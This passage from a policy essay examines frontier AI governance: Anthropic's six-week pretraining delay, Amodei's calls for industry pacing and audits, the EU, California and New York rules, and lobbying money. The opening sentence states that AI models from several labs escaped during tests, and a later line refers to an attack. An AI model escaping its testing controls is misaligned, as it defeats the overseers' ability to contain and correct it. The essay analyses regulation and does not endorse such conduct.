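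After the events of 2026, Anthropic had little reason to think its closest competitors were twice as dangerous as it was, because its own models had escaped during tests just as theirs had. xAI has far lower safety scores and is a better example of a rival to fear, but Anthropic would be more likely to lose its lead to OpenAI or Google.

Kaplan's argument is stronger when rivals are close behind, because a short delay then gives up a larger share of the lead. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie. Many of those models come from China, where American boards and regulators cannot directly slow development.

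### A call for everyone to slow down

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, which Anthropic would no longer promise to do alone. He wrote that spending on safety was not enough and that precautions needed time to catch up. He named commercial incentives as a cause of a race to the bottom. He proposed that labs admit independent evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

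Dario Amodei's rivals committed to little in their replies. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, the only step Anthropic had taken on its own. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitments for xAI. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

Anthropic went no further in its prospectus for investors a month later. Mowshowitz concluded from the document that the company would admit evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also found that its core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei's proposals would slow that process. A company can sensibly want a rule that binds everyone and still race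 until the rule exists, but Anthropic's investors had paid for a plan that assumed the race would continue.

Anthropic did slow down a little by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced at the end of November that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He added that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.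 It would postpone the training again if its safeguards were not good enough in January.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches concedes that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

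The secrecy also makes a delay less useful for safety, because rivals can match a lab's restraint only if they can see it. A delay that outsiders cannot check does little to persuade OpenAI or Google to slow down too. Evaluators inside the company could confirm the dates if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than earlier ones. A lab that had to wait three times a year would wait a total of 42 days under Anthropic's rule and 180 to 270 days under the proposed law, though it could keep using older models in the meantime. Few labs would accept a wait that long while their rivals carried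 on.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz challenged the idea that a lab has to lead to influence the others. Amodei's evidence for the race to the top comes from recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz replied that this also works for a lab in second place. If he is right, a careful lab that falls slightly behind loses less influence than Kaplan's argument assumes, although it could still lose a great deal of revenue.

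### What the law can stop

Amodei wants Congress to pass rules that bind every company at or near the frontier. Under his proposals, labs would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or approved auditors would test the models, and independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's. Officials could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk or its safeguards were too weak for its abilities.

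None of the main rules now in place would let officials do all that.

| Rule | Binding? | When it applies | Can anyone use it to stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on general-purpose models | Yes | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The European Commission can, within the EU |
| California's frontier AI act | Yes | Since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | From January 2027 | No |
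| White House Accord | No | Since September 2026 | No |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can evaluate a model, ask the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if it refuses. At OpenAI's current sales, the maximum fine would be about $1.2 billion. But the Commission would normally act after the model was on the market, and the company could keep selling it outside the EU. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so the Commission probably could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

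California's law gives the state some information about what happens inside labs. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of how they assess the dangers of models they use internally. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document, so the version a regulator reads may not be the one that guides the company's decisions.

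New York's legislature first passed a stronger RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Under the New York law, labs will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has also chosen to rely on independent audits. Audits can expose a lab that ignores its own framework, but auditors cannot order the lab to delay a release.

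Six technology executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed President Trump's Accord in September. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure their AI tools do not hack into systems, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Nobody can sue a company for breaking the Accord. Its main use may be political, because a company that has promised the president it will work with auditors will find it awkward to oppose a law requiring them.

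The labs could also set up their own standards body, which would suit Amodei's proposal that the industry coordinate its pace. American stockbrokers have a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is private and can fine or expel members. It is effective because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a federal agency supervises it. A voluntary body for AI labs could not stop a member from leaving when a rule became expensive. An agreement among competitors to delay their products might also break antitrust law unless Congress exempted it. Michael Hiltzik, a Los Angeles Times columnist, has called the regulatory system that the big AI firms propose tantamount to self-regulation.

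### Money in the making of the law

People who profit from AI also pay to influence the laws that would restrain it. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm, which has invested in OpenAI, gave another $50 million. Reuters found that the group was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races. Some of the candidates it supported wanted federal law to override state AI laws.

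OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave the money personally, and Brockman wrote in 2025 that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation. The New York Times reported that the couple had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million. Still, the donation equals less than six hours of OpenAI's revenue, so it would be a bargain if it prevented a law that would delay even one major release. OpenAI's agreement with California does not explicitly cover lobbying, and it could hardly apply to an executive's private donations.

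Anthropic has spent money on the other side, giving at least $40 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes federal laws overriding state ones. The donation fits its stated beliefs, but also its commercial interest, since strict rules on audits and risk reports would cost the most for rivals that do not yet do such work. Supporters of premise 4 can take both donations as evidence that the law will not be independent of the companies it governs. Anthropic's donation also shows that a lab with a safety mission can fund arguments for stricter rules, which an ordinary company would have less reason to do.

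### Laws for every lab and a body inside each one

Critics of internal bodies can argue that a good law would make them unnecessary. In the worst case of the pause example, where the rival's risk was 10 per cent, the lab's pause raised the total risk from 7 to 7.2 per cent. If a law made both labs pause, and the rival's risk fell only to 9 per cent, the total would fall to 6 per cent, because neither lab would lose ground to the other. No single board or trust can make both labs pause. Amodei himself wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

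An internal body could partly make up for the weaknesses of law. Legislators are slow, and the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until two years after the Act came into force. Officials depend heavily on what companies send them and may not know which test to ask about. A committee inside the lab can read results within days and ask the engineers what they mean. It can also act on a danger that legislators did not foresee.

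A law would make such a committee more willing to act. Directors who hold back a model today have to tell investors that a competitor may release a similar one first, but they would worry less about this if the competitor needed the same approval. However, a lab that has satisfied the regulator may decide that its own committee has nothing left to do. Amodei would guard against this by keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with the regulations.

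Competition from China limits what American law can achieve. If American labs are 6 to 12 months ahead, a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a sixth to a half of that lead, and repeated waits could use up more. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and Mowshowitz lists three bills Amodei supports, including one on the security of advanced chips. Both men think the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

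None of Amodei's proposals deals with who controls a lab's board, although his own company was built on the idea that this matters. The Accord comes closer, because its signatories accepted a board committee and an outside auditor, according to the Associated Press. Congress could make both compulsory, but Zuckerberg would still have enough votes at Meta to replace the directors on the committee.
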